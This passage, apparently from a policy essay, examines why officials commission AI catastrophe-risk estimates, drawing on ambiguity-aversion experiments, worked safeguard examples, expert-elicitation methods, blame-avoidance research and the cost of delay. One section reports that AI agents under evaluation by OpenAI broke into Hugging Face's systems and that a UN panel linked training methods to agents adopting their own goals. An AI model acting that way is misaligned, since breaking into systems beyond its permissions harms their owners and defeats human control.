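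Most participants moved towards the models' forecasts, but on average their second answers were still closer to their first answers than to the forecasts. Only 19% adopted the forecasts almost exactly, and 18% didn't change their answers at all. Business-school students who had prepared for a mock climate negotiation started with similar views and moved further.

Bosetti and colleagues suggest several reasons. The policymakers were more confident in their first answers than the students were. Negotiators, who stayed furthest from the forecasts, may have been reluctant to depart from their country's official position. Some participants may also have doubted that emissions would follow the path described and answered a different question from the one the researchers asked, which would make them look more stubborn than they were.

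The format of the forecasts mattered too, though it had no significant effect on the students. Some participants saw only the models' average and a box covering 90% of the predictions. Others also saw the outlying predictions, and a third group saw a dot for every model. The third group gave answers closer to the forecasts for every temperature range except the highest. Participants found all three formats equally credible.

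This is a reason to show officials every expert's estimate of AI risk instead of a median and a range, though it might not work as well as it did for climate. Climate models share much of the same physics, so their dots cluster. Estimates of AI risk would be scattered from nearly zero to more than one half, and a minister could pick whichever dot suited them. No one has tried the experiment with AI.

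Neither Paris study measured what policymakers would pay for an estimate. The urn experiment counted someone who would have paid a cent for known odds the same as someone who would have paid a month's salary. The climate forecasts were free, and the participants hadn't asked for them. The Brazilian officials did give up lottery tickets for research findings, but those findings were about a measured effect on children's test scores. The link between disliking unknown odds and commissioning a study is therefore theoretical.

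### Precaution instead of study

In theory, a cautious official may want to act without waiting for a study. Suppose an official in the safeguard example will say only that there is a 5% to 60% chance that the risk is 9%, and judges each option by its worst expected loss within that range. Economists call this a maxmin rule, the simplest way to model ambiguity aversion.

Without the safeguard, the expected loss is $1 billion if the risk is 1% and $9 billion if it is 9%. The worst case is a 60% chance of the higher risk, which gives an expected loss of 0.4 × $1 billion + 0.6 × $9 billion, or $5.8 billion. The safeguard costs $2 billion and halves that loss, for a total of $4.9 billion. Because this is less than $5.8 billion, the official buys the safeguard at once, whereas the official with settled odds of one in four turned it down.

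With a perfect study, the cautious official could skip the safeguard when the risk is 1%, for an expected loss of $1 billion, and buy it when the risk is 9%, for a total of $6.5 billion. The worst case is now 0.4 × $1 billion + 0.6 × $6.5 billion, or $4.3 billion. The study is therefore worth $4.9 billion minus $4.3 billion, or $600 million. The official with settled odds would have paid slightly more, $625 million.

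So ambiguity aversion made this official more willing to act and slightly less interested in learning the true risk. Berger and Bosetti cite economic models of climate policy with a similar result, where ambiguity aversion justifies stricter environmental rules. But how much the official would pay depends heavily on the top of the range. The bottom doesn't matter here, because a higher chance of the 9% risk makes every option look worse.

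| Highest plausible chance of the 9% risk | Choice without a study | Value of a perfect study |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Don't buy the safeguard | $625 million |
| 35% | Don't buy | $875 million |
| 50% | Buy | $750 million |
| 60% | Buy | $600 million |
| 80% | Buy | $300 million |

As with settled odds, a study is worth most when the decision is finely balanced, which happens here when the highest plausible chance is 37.5%. More pessimism makes the study more attractive up to that point and less attractive beyond it. Ambiguity aversion raises demand for the study as long as the highest plausible chance is below about 58%.

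*The Price for Information about Probabilities and its Relation with Capacities* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2010) reports that Snow, in *Ambiguity and the value of information* (2010), proved that information which resolves ambiguity is worth more when there is more ambiguity, and more to people who are more averse to it. Snow's decision-makers attach probabilities to the possible odds and give extra weight to the bad ones, rather than looking only at the worst case. The safeguard example shows that the result doesn't hold under every form of caution, so the result alone can't establish that nervous officials will commission more studies.

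Real studies are sometimes wrong, and their errors matter more to a cautious official. If the analysts are right 80% of the time, their report is worth $180 million to the official whose range of odds goes up to 60%, compared with $275 million to the official with settled odds. Nobody knows how accurate AI risk analysts are. If the cautious official thinks they might be right only 60% of the time, the report is worth nothing, because a "low" finding isn't reassuring enough to justify dropping the safeguard.

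Caution can also lead to doing nothing. Suppose the official fears that the safeguard may remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half. Even if the risk were certainly 9%, the safeguard would then prevent an expected loss of $0.9 billion at a cost of $2 billion, so the official doesn't buy it, and no estimate of the risk would change that decision. By the maxmin rule, even a separate test of the safeguard has no value, because its worst result, that the safeguard barely works, would leave the decision unchanged. This strange conclusion is a good reason not to take the rule as advice. But the example shows why ambiguity aversion alone doesn't predict whether a government will regulate AI, because some officials worry most about unknown harm from the technology and others about rules that may cost a lot and achieve little.

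### Comfort when nothing can change

An official might also want an estimate just to stop wondering, even if it affects no choice. This comfort motive is easy to confuse with ambiguity aversion, which is a preference between options, such as betting on an urn with known odds rather than one with unknown odds. Standard models of ambiguity aversion don't imply that people will pay for an estimate that only comforts them.

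To see why, suppose the safeguard doesn't exist, so the cautious official can do nothing about the risk. The worst expected loss is $5.8 billion. A perfect study would reveal whether the expected loss is $1 billion or $9 billion. Before reading it, the official still thinks there may be a 60% chance of the bad answer, so the worst expected loss with the study is 0.4 × $1 billion + 0.6 × $9 billion, which is again $5.8 billion. The study is worth nothing to the official because someone who is pessimistic about the risk is equally pessimistic about what the study will find.

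Comfort as a motive requires a further assumption. The official may like knowing for its own sake, as people like knowing how a film ends, or may be pessimistic about unknown odds but not about what a study will find. Suppose they use the 60% figure while the risk is unknown, but put the chance that a study will report 9% at one in four. Their expected loss then appears to fall from $5.8 billion to $3 billion as soon as they order the study, so they would pay up to $2.8 billion for it even though its result can't change anything.

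Attanasi and Montesano's model has this second feature. A person must bet on a given colour being drawn from an urn with an unknown mix. They can pay to learn the mix first, but can't then change or drop the bet. Under ordinary expected-utility theory, the information is worthless. In their model, an ambiguity-averse person pays for it because they judge the bet pessimistically only while the mix is unknown. Someone with the strongest possible aversion to ambiguity and no aversion to risk would pay half the difference between the prizes, or €25 if the prizes are €50 and nothing. Attanasi and Montesano propose this as a way to measure ambiguity aversion in a laboratory. The model describes how comfort might work, but it is not evidence that officials seek comfort.

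Ambiguity-averse people may prefer to avoid some information. Li (2015) worked out when people who stick to their original plans dislike partial information, which narrows down the possibilities without settling them. Li calls this condition Event Complementarity, and it is closely related to ambiguity aversion in the most popular models.

An urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix shows how this can happen. A bet that wins on black or yellow has a known two-in-three chance. Suppose that after the draw, someone offers to tell you only whether the ball is yellow. If it isn't, it must be red or black, and you no longer know your chance of winning because you don't know how many balls are black. An official may likewise feel less sure of the odds after reading a report that establishes what an AI system can do but leaves open whether its developer can control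 it.

Whether an estimate brings comfort also depends on what it is. An official who learns that the risk is 9%, and has no way to reduce it, can no longer hope it is 1%, so some people would rather not ask. If officials do commission some estimates for comfort, they should request ones they expect to be reassuring, or at least vague enough to tolerate.

### The fear of having to explain a choice

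Much ambiguity aversion may come from worrying about what other people will think. Someone who loses a bet at unknown odds may look foolish for having taken it, while a loss at known odds is put down to bad luck.

Curley, Yates and Abrams (1986), in *Psychological sources of ambiguity avoidance*, ran five experiments to test six explanations for why people avoid unknown odds. People's choices were affected only by the expectation that others would judge the decision, which led them to choose the option that would be easiest to justify. The other explanations included suspicion that the urn with unknown odds was rigged and fear of blaming oneself later.

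*Causes of ambiguity aversion* (Trautmann, Vieider and Wakker, 2008) begins with a similar test, in which 41 students made an imaginary choice between €15 at known fifty-fifty odds and €16 at unknown odds. Some students first had to write down their name and email address, because a member of the economics department might ask them to explain their choice. Of these, 79% chose the known odds, compared with 50% of the rest. The sample was small, and the difference would narrowly miss statistical significance in a two-sided test.

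In their main experiment, each of 140 students received one of two films on DVD, and a draw at known or unknown odds decided which. Most students strongly preferred one film, but an observer couldn't guess which. Some students told the experimenter their favourite before the draw. The others kept it secret, so nobody else could tell whether they had got the film they wanted.

Of the students who had named their favourite film, 65% chose the known odds, compared with 33% of those who had kept it secret, so the aversion disappeared in the second group. When the draw at unknown odds was 50 cents cheaper, the shares were 43% and 17%. The students who kept their favourite secret also seem to have cared about appearances afterwards, since suspiciously many of those who had taken the unknown odds said they had won the film they wanted.

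A later replication supports the effect of being judged but not the claim that it is the only cause. Yiu (2022), in *Curley, Yates & Abram, 1986*, tested 804 Americans online and found support for two other explanations, that people expected to regret the ambiguous choice and that they suspected the odds were biased against them. Someone who fears regret will dislike unknown odds even when no one is judging them.

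The Paris participants made their choices in face-to-face interviews, so part of their ambiguity aversion may also have come from being watched. Nobody has compared officials' public and private choices. But ministers can expect to be asked about most of their important decisions, and if they behave like the students, they will dislike unknown odds more in office than in private. They may then want an estimate to help them explain what they did, which is closer to protection from blame than to comfort.

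Trautmann and colleagues also came closer than the Paris studies to measuring what people would pay for known odds. In a third experiment, 63 students knew that the experimenter would read their choices aloud to a small group. They said they would pay an average of €2.11 more for a €15 bet at known odds than for the same bet at unknown odds. The average difference was €2.91 among the half who were more sensitive to disapproval and €1.28 among the other half. These payments were hypothetical and would have bought a different bet, whereas an official who commissions an estimate of AI risk can at best learn more about the risk they already face.

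### Asking for Belief and Plausibility

A single probability can make officials feel that they know the odds when they don't. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests making that ignorance visible. Policymakers would still ask experts how likely a catastrophe is, but they would also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

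Lohn's example is a die with three hidden sides. Of the three sides you can see, one has a star and two are blank. You know of only one star among the six sides, so the evidence supports a star on the next roll only to the extent of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Plausibility is whatever the evidence against a star leaves open. Two sides are known to be blank, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. You might estimate the probability at 1/3, because one visible side in three has a star. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three sides you haven't seen. If you could see them, Belief, Plausibility and probability would all be the same number.

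An expert's answers can be written as three numbers that add up to one: evidence for catastrophe (C), evidence against it (N), and ignorance. Lohn calculates the probability from the first two alone, as C/(C + N). An expert with C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and no ignorance gives a probability of 25%. So does one with C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and ignorance of 0.996. Plausibility, which is C plus ignorance, is 25% for the first expert and 99.7% for the second, who is saying that almost nothing is known.

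This difference matters to an official deciding whether to pay for research, because the first expert thinks there is nothing left to learn and the second thinks nearly all the work remains. The official could also use the numbers to see what a disagreement is about. Lohn points out that two groups with probabilities of 0.1% and 25% could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, and disagree only about how much evidence there is against it.

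The die also shows how much a probability depends on what people assume about the part they can't see. Lohn gets 1/3 by assuming that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. Someone who gave each hidden side an even chance of having a star would answer 5/12, or about 42%. For the expert who knows almost nothing about AI catastrophe, the same change of assumption raises the probability from 25% to about 50%.

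Combining several experts' estimates is harder. Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's estimate is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and their Plausibility is 100%, because both have some evidence for catastrophe and neither has any against it. If the remaining 85% and 80% are evidence against catastrophe, the result depends on how one treats the conflict between the experts. Dempster's rule, a standard method, spreads the conflict across the other answers in proportion, which gives a Belief and Plausibility of 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

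In the safeguard example, where the threshold is 4%, an official who went by combined Belief would buy the safeguard under Dempster's rule but not under Yager's. Lohn acknowledges that such differences between rules are an important shortcoming. Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence, but AI experts read many of the same papers, so Lohn recommends a method closer to averaging for people who interpret shared evidence differently. An official would have to know whether the experts' evidence was independent or shared before trusting the result.

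The new numbers are no easier to check than the old ones. Lohn accepts that experts' judgements of the evidence deserve as much scepticism as their probabilities, and may be less accurate because analysts have more practice with probabilities. His main aim is clearer thinking and communication. Asking the two extra questions seems enough to achieve that, even if nobody puts the answers through a formula. An expert who has to describe the evidence on each side tells an official more than one who just says "25%".

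But Plausibility could easily mislead. If experts had no evidence for a harm and were 90% certain it wouldn't happen, its Plausibility would still be 10%, well above the 4% threshold. An official who treated that figure as a probability would buy safeguards against almost any new technology. Lohn expects high Plausibility figures to prompt more aggressive policy on AI, and such policy might be right for a harm as large as extinction. But the figure would be high mainly because people know so little, and the official would still have to decide how much to spend on a danger that nobody has ruled out.

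## Legitimacy and protection from blame

An official who decides whether to spend money on a possible danger will have to defend the decision to parliament, auditors and the press. An AI risk estimate can help, even if it did not influence the decision, by giving the decision legitimacy or protecting the official from blame. The two motives often go together, but a government needs legitimacy even when nothing goes wrong.

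### Reports that nobody reads

Feldman and March (1981) point out in *Information in organizations as signal and symbol* that organisations request reports they don't read, collect facts that have no bearing on any decision, and ask for more information before they have used what they have. If they gathered information only to make better choices, they would stop once the next report cost more than it was worth.

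Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012) summarises Feldman and March's explanations for why organisations gather information they don't use. Some are mundane. People can absorb only so much, and a lot of what reaches them is irrelevant. The staff who gather information often don't use it themselves, so they may aim for volume. Organisations also routinely monitor their surroundings, and most of what they collect that way never calls for action.

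Other explanations involve conflict. Decision-makers know that critics will review their choices in hindsight, so they collect information on every outcome anyone might later ask about. People with an agenda supply information to win arguments. Listeners learn to distrust it, and rivals supply more in response.

Feldman and March's best-known explanation for why organizations gather information is that it symbolizes careful decision-making. Outsiders can rarely judge whether a decision was good, but they can see whether the people who made it gathered information first. Collecting a lot of information therefore makes a decision more credible, whether or not anyone uses it.

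This probably applies to AI catastrophe, where outsiders may never be able to judge the result. If a government buys a safeguard and no catastrophe happens, nobody will know whether the safeguard prevented one, so critics and supporters will argue about the procedure instead.

An unread report doesn't prove that it was commissioned as a symbol. US cities got real information from trials of their letters but took little notice of it when deciding which letters to send, and DellaVigna and colleagues attributed this to inertia. Feldman and March interpreted earlier studies of organisations and didn't measure how often symbolism was the reason for gathering information.

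The political scientist Christina Boswell distinguished three uses of expertise in *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* (2009), a study of migration policy in Britain, Germany and the European Commission. First, expertise can guide policy. A ministry might tighten a rule because tests showed that an AI model was dangerous. Second, it can lend authority to an organisation. A new AI ministry might keep a research unit mainly to show that it understands its subject. Third, it can support a position that the ministry already holds.

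How much the experts' findings matter depends on what policymakers want from them. A ministry that wants guidance needs accurate findings. If it wants authority, it needs respected experts but doesn't have to use their report. A minister who wants support for a position needs findings that favour it and will quote whichever panel provides them. Boswell expected organisations to seek authority from experts mainly when their results are hard to see and outsiders therefore judge them by what they announce. AI ministries would fit that description.

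In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian of science Theodore Porter argued that officials turn to strict calculation when other people don't trust their judgement, because a number produced by fixed rules looks as though nobody chose it. French state engineers of the nineteenth century had a secure place in the elite and could rely more on their own discretion. The US Army Corps of Engineers had to defend its dams and flood works against railways, power companies and rival agencies, and under that pressure cost-benefit analysis became increasingly standardised.

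Officials who regulate AI have opponents too, including companies that know the technology better than they do. But there are no fixed rules for calculating the chance of an AI catastrophe, and a hostile MP can quickly find an expert who gives a very different figure. An official who wants the protection Porter described may therefore be safer following a careful procedure without giving a number.

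### The general's weather forecasts

Officials may want forecasts they know to be worthless, if a well-known story about the economist Kenneth Arrow is true. Arrow was a weather officer in the US Army Air Force during the Second World War, and some of his colleagues had to forecast the weather a month ahead. Statisticians in the unit found that these forecasts did no better than chance. The forecasters agreed and asked permission to stop. *Why economic forecasting is such a worthless waste of time* (Syll, 2014) quotes Arrow's account of the reply: "The Commanding General is well aware that the forecasts are no good", but he needed them "for planning purposes".

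The story comes from an autobiographical essay that Arrow wrote for *Eminent Economists*, a collection edited by Michael Szenberg and published more than forty years after the war. The general's reply rests on Arrow's memory, and the famous wording is a paraphrase, since Arrow wrote that the reply read "approximately" like this. An earlier biographical sketch, *Kenneth J. Arrow* (1986), supports the first half of the story, in which the Weather Division's young statisticians tested the existing methods against historical averages for the same date.

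The general in Arrow's story, which people usually tell as a joke about bureaucracy, may have had a sensible reason for wanting the forecasts. Supply officers, pilots and engineers all had to plan for the same month, and a shared guess would at least have kept their plans consistent. But historical averages would have done that just as well, without any forecasters. Perhaps the general wanted the forecasts for their authority, because one signed by meteorologists carried more weight in a staff meeting than a table of averages. We can't tell which it was, because Arrow didn't record what anyone did with the forecasts.

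### Two international assessments

Governments have commissioned two large international assessments of AI, and both get most of their authority from how they were produced. The nations at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, ordered the first. More than 100 experts contributed to its latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated someone to an advisory panel. The experts had full discretion over the content, and the report gives no overall likelihood of catastrophe.

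The UN General Assembly created the second, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and its mandate is to document scientific agreement and disagreement while staying "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". It published a preliminary report in July 2026 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). In the executive summary, the panel warns that AI's abilities are improving faster than methods for managing the risks and that this gap may lead to catastrophic outcomes, but doesn't estimate how likely they are.

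No government endorsed either report by taking part or by nominating an adviser. The UN panel's disclaimer states that its report doesn't represent the views of the UN or of any government, and that no member has to endorse every point. The members affirm "broad" agreement, which still has some value because they include people from the United States, China, Russia and Iran.

This arrangement suits a government that wants legitimacy, because it can cite the report without committing to follow it. But the UN panel would be a poor source for a government that claimed to have considered every catastrophic risk from AI. The General Assembly restricted the panel to non-military matters, so it leaves out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of the malicious use of chemical and biological technology.

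The panel was just as careful about likelihood after a serious incident. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a brief on the breach in September. In the brief, the panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it warns readers not to take that uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable.

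Given the available evidence, this is a reasonable position for scientists. It also suits officials, since a minister could quote it to support either acting or waiting. The panel didn't soften everything to get agreement, though. In its announcement, it described the traditional way of safeguarding AI as "unravelling" and blamed current training methods for leading agents to adopt their own goals.

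So far, the UN has mainly planned to use the panel's work in discussions. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, the July report was meant to give governments a common scientific starting point at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva that month, and the next annual report will inform a second meeting in New York in May 2027. This role is modest because a delegation can accept a starting point and still object to everything that follows. It would be much stronger evidence of influence if governments cited the report as their reason for a law or treaty.

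A minister who cites both assessments should also be careful about treating them as independent. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. The panel also cites the Safety Report for one of its central ideas, the "evidence dilemma": policymakers must either decide with too little evidence or wait until it may be too late. Much of the agreement between the two reports comes from the same people reading the same research, though that doesn't make either report wrong.

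### Why a shared account could be useful

Dismissing a report because governments wanted it for its authority would be too cynical. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state owes people a justification when it restricts what they may do. If so, an official who seeks recognised expert support may be fulfilling a duty as well as managing appearances.

Shared authority can also help governments agree later. Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, reports that the UN panel's two chairs described their work as a common baseline for all governments, including those of countries that develop no AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance, and that even many rich countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. For a government without its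 own experts, the report could improve decisions as well as make them look respectable.

The argument is less obvious for governments that can commission their own studies. Suppose two countries must buy the $2 billion safeguard together or not at all. As before, the risk has a one-in-four chance of being 9% and is otherwise 1%. Each country commissions a study that is right 80% of the time, and they buy only if both studies report a high risk. If the studies' errors are independent, having two studies is worth about $355 million to the countries together. A single shared study of the same quality is worth only $275 million, because there is no second study to catch its false alarms.

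On accuracy alone, the two countries should keep their separate studies, but the studies will disagree 32% of the time, and each government may believe its own experts. A government that dislikes the safeguard can also look for an analyst who will report a low risk whatever the evidence. If it always finds one, the countries never buy the safeguard, and the national studies are worth nothing. A shared study keeps its value of $275 million as long as both governments agree to accept its result before seeing it.

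That condition is hard to meet, because a government can disown a shared report as easily as it can commission a rival one, and members of the General Assembly haven't promised to act on anything the panel finds. The Danish politicians who misread evidence against their views kept misreading it when they were given more. But it is more awkward for a government to reject a panel that includes one of its own citizens than to reject a foreign government's study, and even more awkward if it voted to create the panel before knowing the findings.

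The panel's findings probably have to be less precise to be widely accepted. Forty people from 37 countries can agree that AI may lead to catastrophe much more easily than they can agree on whether the probability is 2% or 20%. The panel could publish each member's estimate separately, which would fit its mandate to document disagreement. But some members might then have to defend their estimates at home, and newspapers would probably report the highest one.

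### Whether an inquiry protects the minister

Studies of blame start from the observation that voters who lose from a policy are more likely to notice it and act on it than voters who gain. In an influential 1986 article, the political scientist Kent Weaver concluded that politicians care more about avoiding blame than about winning credit. *If They Get It Right* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2006) distinguishes avoiding blame in advance, as when a legislator votes against a risky bill to escape later criticism, from reacting to blame that already exists, as when a minister appoints an inquiry after a disaster.

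In Britain, ministers usually decide whether to hold a public inquiry, even into events for which they may be responsible. Scholars have suggested that an inquiry can help ministers by making an issue look less political, gaining time and blocking other investigations. Holding one may also give the impression that the minister isn't among the suspects. A judge often leads the inquiry, so the government may benefit from what the legal scholar Gavin Drewry called "borrowed authority", because the public is more likely to believe a judge who clears the government than a minister who does.

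Sulitzeanu-Kenan tested two of these ideas: that appointing an inquiry reduces the blame on the minister, and that an inquiry's verdict has more influence than a politician's. A total of 474 British citizens took part in the two online experiments in July 2004. They all read an invented news story about Nerpo, a drug that the Department of Health had approved and then been slow to withdraw. The story was based on Opren, an arthritis drug that its makers withdrew in 1982 after 83 people died.

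In the first experiment, half the participants also read that the health minister had appointed a senior judge to investigate. They held the minister just as responsible as the other participants did, and they blamed the department and the drug safety agency just as much. The results gave no hint of an effect, though with only about a hundred people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small one.

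In the second experiment, participants read a verdict on the affair that either cleared the department or criticised it. Some were told that the verdict came from a judge's inquiry. Others were told that it came from a politician, who was the minister if the verdict cleared the department and the leader of the opposition if it criticised it. Participants then rated how biased the verdict was, and Sulitzeanu-Kenan converted these ratings into a ten-point credibility score.

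| Verdict | Credibility from a politician | Credibility from a judge's inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Clears the department | 3.85 | 4.13 |
| Criticises the department | 3.77 | 6.22 |

Readers found the judge much more credible than a politician when criticising the government, but hardly more credible when clearing it. They assigned less responsibility after a favourable verdict (6.97 points) than after a critical one (7.69). This difference didn't depend significantly on who gave the verdict, so a politician's favourable verdict would have protected a minister from blame about as much as a judge's.

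Sulitzeanu-Kenan calls this "conditional credibility", and it needn't mean the readers were unreasonable. Most found the critical verdict more accurate, whoever gave it. If you are fairly sure a department is at fault and a judge then clears it, you have some reason to doubt the judge. By the same reasoning, the pattern might disappear, or even reverse, if the government looked innocent from the start. Sulitzeanu-Kenan accepts that one story can't settle this and calls for tests with other stories.

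Much the same happened in a real case in 2003, when Tony Blair's government appointed Lord Hutton, a senior judge, to investigate the death of David Kelly, a government weapons scientist. Commentators praised Hutton's independence while they expected him to criticise the government. When his report largely favoured it, many of them ridiculed him. A parliamentary committee chairman later suggested to Hutton that he had gone from "sainted" to "establishment lackey" the moment he reported, and Hutton agreed. Voting intentions barely changed after the report.

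A government that hopes a reassuring panel on AI will protect it from blame may be disappointed in the same way. People who already fear AI could conclude that the panel is biased, but they would believe a frightening report and blame the government if it had done little. Nobody has repeated the experiment with AI, however, and many people may have weaker opinions about a future risk than about a drug that has already harmed patients.

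The experiments tested whether inquiries reduce blame, not why ministers appoint them. Ministers may be mistaken about what works, and they may also want advantages that a questionnaire can't measure, such as time. Sulitzeanu-Kenan's *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame* (2010) examined ministers' behaviour instead. It used British broadsheet newspapers from 1984 to 2003 to find events that might have led to an inquiry, then compared those that did with a random sample of the 620 that didn't. Epidemiologists use the same design to study rare diseases.

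Coders judged how close the blame came to the government, and counted it as remote if it fell on private individuals, companies or local authorities. The study also measured newspaper coverage of each event and the government's popularity. Short-term blame avoidance, coverage and popularity all strongly influenced the decision to appoint an inquiry.

This is better evidence about motives than an experiment on the public, because it concerns choices that ministers actually made. But it compares events that differ in many ways. Disasters that get heavy press coverage are often serious, so a minister who cared only about learning from them might also be more likely to order an inquiry. Blame avoidance also doesn't always favour an inquiry, since the inquiry might find the minister at fault.

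The studies also cover cases quite different from AI forecasts. An inquiry examines a past event, usually while victims and journalists demand to know who was responsible. A forecast concerns harm that may never happen, and the official who ordered the forecast may have left politics by the time anyone looks for someone to blame. Sulitzeanu-Kenan excluded policy advisory commissions and inquiries required by law. Many official AI assessments fall into those two groups, including the ones ordered by the US Congress.

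The UN panel's brief on the OpenAI incident is closer to an inquiry, since it examined the causes of a real failure. But the panel already existed and can publish briefs on urgent subjects as they arise, so no minister had to decide whether an investigation would be embarrassing. Governments that wanted to limit blame avoidance could likewise give a standing body the right to choose what it examines.

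### Asking for a warning, or avoiding one

Before any harm occurs, a wish to avoid blame can lead an official either to request an estimate or to prevent anyone from producing one. An official who requests one can later say that they consulted experts. The students who expected to explain their choices to an economist mostly took the bet with known odds, which gave them something to point to, and an estimate does the same for an official. But an estimate also records what the official knew and when. If it was alarming and the official did nothing, critics can quote it against them for years.

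The safeguard example can show when each effect is stronger. Suppose the official cares only about blame, measured in points. After a catastrophe, the public assigns 10 points if the official never asked for an estimate, 4 if the official asked and did what the estimate implied, and 20 if the official received a high estimate and ignored it. The points are invented, but their order seems plausible.

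Without an estimate, the official doesn't buy the safeguard. The average chance of the catastrophe is 3%, so the expected blame is 0.3 points. Suppose instead that the official orders a perfect study and can act on it. If the risk is 1%, doing nothing is the right response. If it is 9%, the official buys the safeguard, which halves the risk. Expected blame falls to 0.075 points, a quarter of what it was, so the official should ask for the study.

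If an official has no safeguard to buy, a low estimate still offers some protection, but the official can only ignore a high one. Asking for a study therefore raises expected blame to 0.48 points, and the official is better off not asking. Even if ignoring a warning brought 12 points of blame, only slightly more than never having asked, the study would bring no benefit.

The official has a strong reason to avoid the study, even though there is a three-in-four chance that it will be reassuring. The official is blamed only if the catastrophe happens, and three-quarters of the chance of that comes from the 9% case. So if the catastrophe is ever investigated, the investigators will probably find a warning in the file.

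Officials who can require tests, stop a purchase or fund a safeguard therefore have good reason to want an estimate as cover. Those without such powers have reason to avoid one, unless they think a warning would persuade parliament to grant them the powers. This is unfortunate, because a country with weak powers over AI may most need to hear that its powers are too weak.

Whether officials ask for an estimate also depends on the answer they expect. Officials who are confident that the experts will be reassuring have little to lose by asking, even if they can't act. But an official who has just approved a large AI project, and suspects the experts would have advised against it, has a strong reason not to ask. Asking also gives officials more protection from blame when critics are sure to check whether they took advice. A public hearing or a legal duty to consult makes it harder to explain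 why they didn't.

Policymakers have less reason to stay ignorant once other people have warned them. When the UN panel published its report in July 2026, two UN officials tried to make inaction harder to excuse. Secretary-General António Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know." UN News' *'The science is here'* (2026) also quotes Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, who said that the realities of unequal access to AI were now "on the record" and "impossible to set aside".

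In the example, if such warnings raised the blame for never having asked from 10 points to 20, the same as for ignoring an estimate, the official with no safeguard would expect 0.6 points of blame without a study and 0.48 with one. Asking would then be safer. A published international report may therefore lead nervous governments to commission national ones, even if their advisers already knew everything in it.

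Warnings have to be specific to have much effect. When a report to every government covers everything from child safety to loss of control, each government can say the warning was meant for someone else. A minister who receives a letter about one decision will find that much harder to say. A minister who ignores it can be blamed politically even without a legal duty to act on it. The letter may also matter in court, though whether it creates legal liability depends on the duties that the country's law places on its officials.

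Officials who can't avoid an estimate may still try to influence its form. A verbal warning is safer for them than a number, a wide range is safer than a narrow one, and private advice is safer than a published report unless it leaks. The lack of risk thresholds, which the Commons committee criticised, also protects ministers, because nobody can show that they ignored a high estimate if the government never defined "high". Experts may have good scientific reasons for the same vagueness, so vague wording alone isn't evidence that anyone was avoiding blame.

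The AI Security Institute's letter to Andy Burnham could both protect him from blame and expose him to it. The passages he read out to MPs gave no probability, so no one could accuse him of ignoring a specific figure. But reading the warning aloud put it on the public record under his name. If people do lose control of a powerful AI system while he is in office, he can show that he listened to his experts, but his opponents can ask what he did about the warning.

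## Delay: when more study postpones a decision

A minister who has heard a warning about AI can act on it, reject it or ask for more study. Asking for more study is often easiest, because it looks responsible and commits the government to nothing. It may also be the best choice. Governments order reports both when they need an answer and when they are stalling, so judging the request depends on what is lost by waiting.

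### The price of waiting

The perfect study of the $2 billion safeguard was worth $625 million, but only if waiting for it was free. Suppose the safeguard loses a share d of its benefit while the study runs, perhaps because the harm may happen in the meantime, or because companies will have released systems that nobody can recall. If the risk turns out to be 9%, the safeguard will prevent an expected loss of (1 − d) × $4.5 billion and still cost $2 billion. There is a one-in-four chance of that result, so the study is worth

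0.25 × ((1 − d) × $4.5 billion − $2 billion)

If the wait destroys a third of the benefit, this comes to $250 million. Once it destroys five-ninths, the study is worth nothing, because the safeguard then costs as much as it saves even when the risk is high. An official who dislikes the safeguard doesn't need to dispute the danger, because a long enough study will make refusal the sensible choice whatever it finds.

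This government would have turned the safeguard down without a study, so waiting loses it only the study's fee. A government that would otherwise have acted can lose more. If its officials think the 9% risk is as likely as the 1% risk, they would buy the safeguard today and expect a net gain of $500 million. If waiting for a study destroys a third of the safeguard's benefit, the study adds nothing, and a longer wait leaves them worse off than if they had acted without one.

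| Share of the benefit lost while waiting | Value of the study if the government would otherwise refuse (one-in-four chance of the 9% risk) | Value if it would otherwise buy (even odds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | $625 million | $750 million |
| One-sixth | about $440 million | $375 million |
| One-third | $250 million | 0 |
| Five-ninths | 0 | −$500 million |

Either government might do better by buying the safeguard now and withdrawing it if the study is reassuring. Suppose the government that puts the chance of the 9% risk at one in four would lose a third of the safeguard's benefit by waiting for the study. If it can get all its money back, buying first is worth $750 million, three times as much as waiting, because it has full protection from the start if the risk is high and gets a refund if the risk is low.

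Refunds are rarely complete, and there is a three-in-four chance this government will want one. If it can't recover $500 million of the cost, buying first is worth $375 million, which is still better than waiting. If it can't recover $1 billion, buying first is worth nothing. With these numbers, buying first is better when the share of the cost lost by withdrawing is smaller than the share of the benefit lost by waiting.

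Withdrawing a rule also has to be politically realistic. The American cities that tested new letters mostly kept doing what they already did, and laws are probably harder to change than letters, since agencies hire staff to run them and companies adapt to them. People who oppose a temporary rule have reason to fear that it will become permanent. But the absence of a rule can also be hard to change, so a temporary delay can last much longer than promised.

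### How much evidence a rule needs

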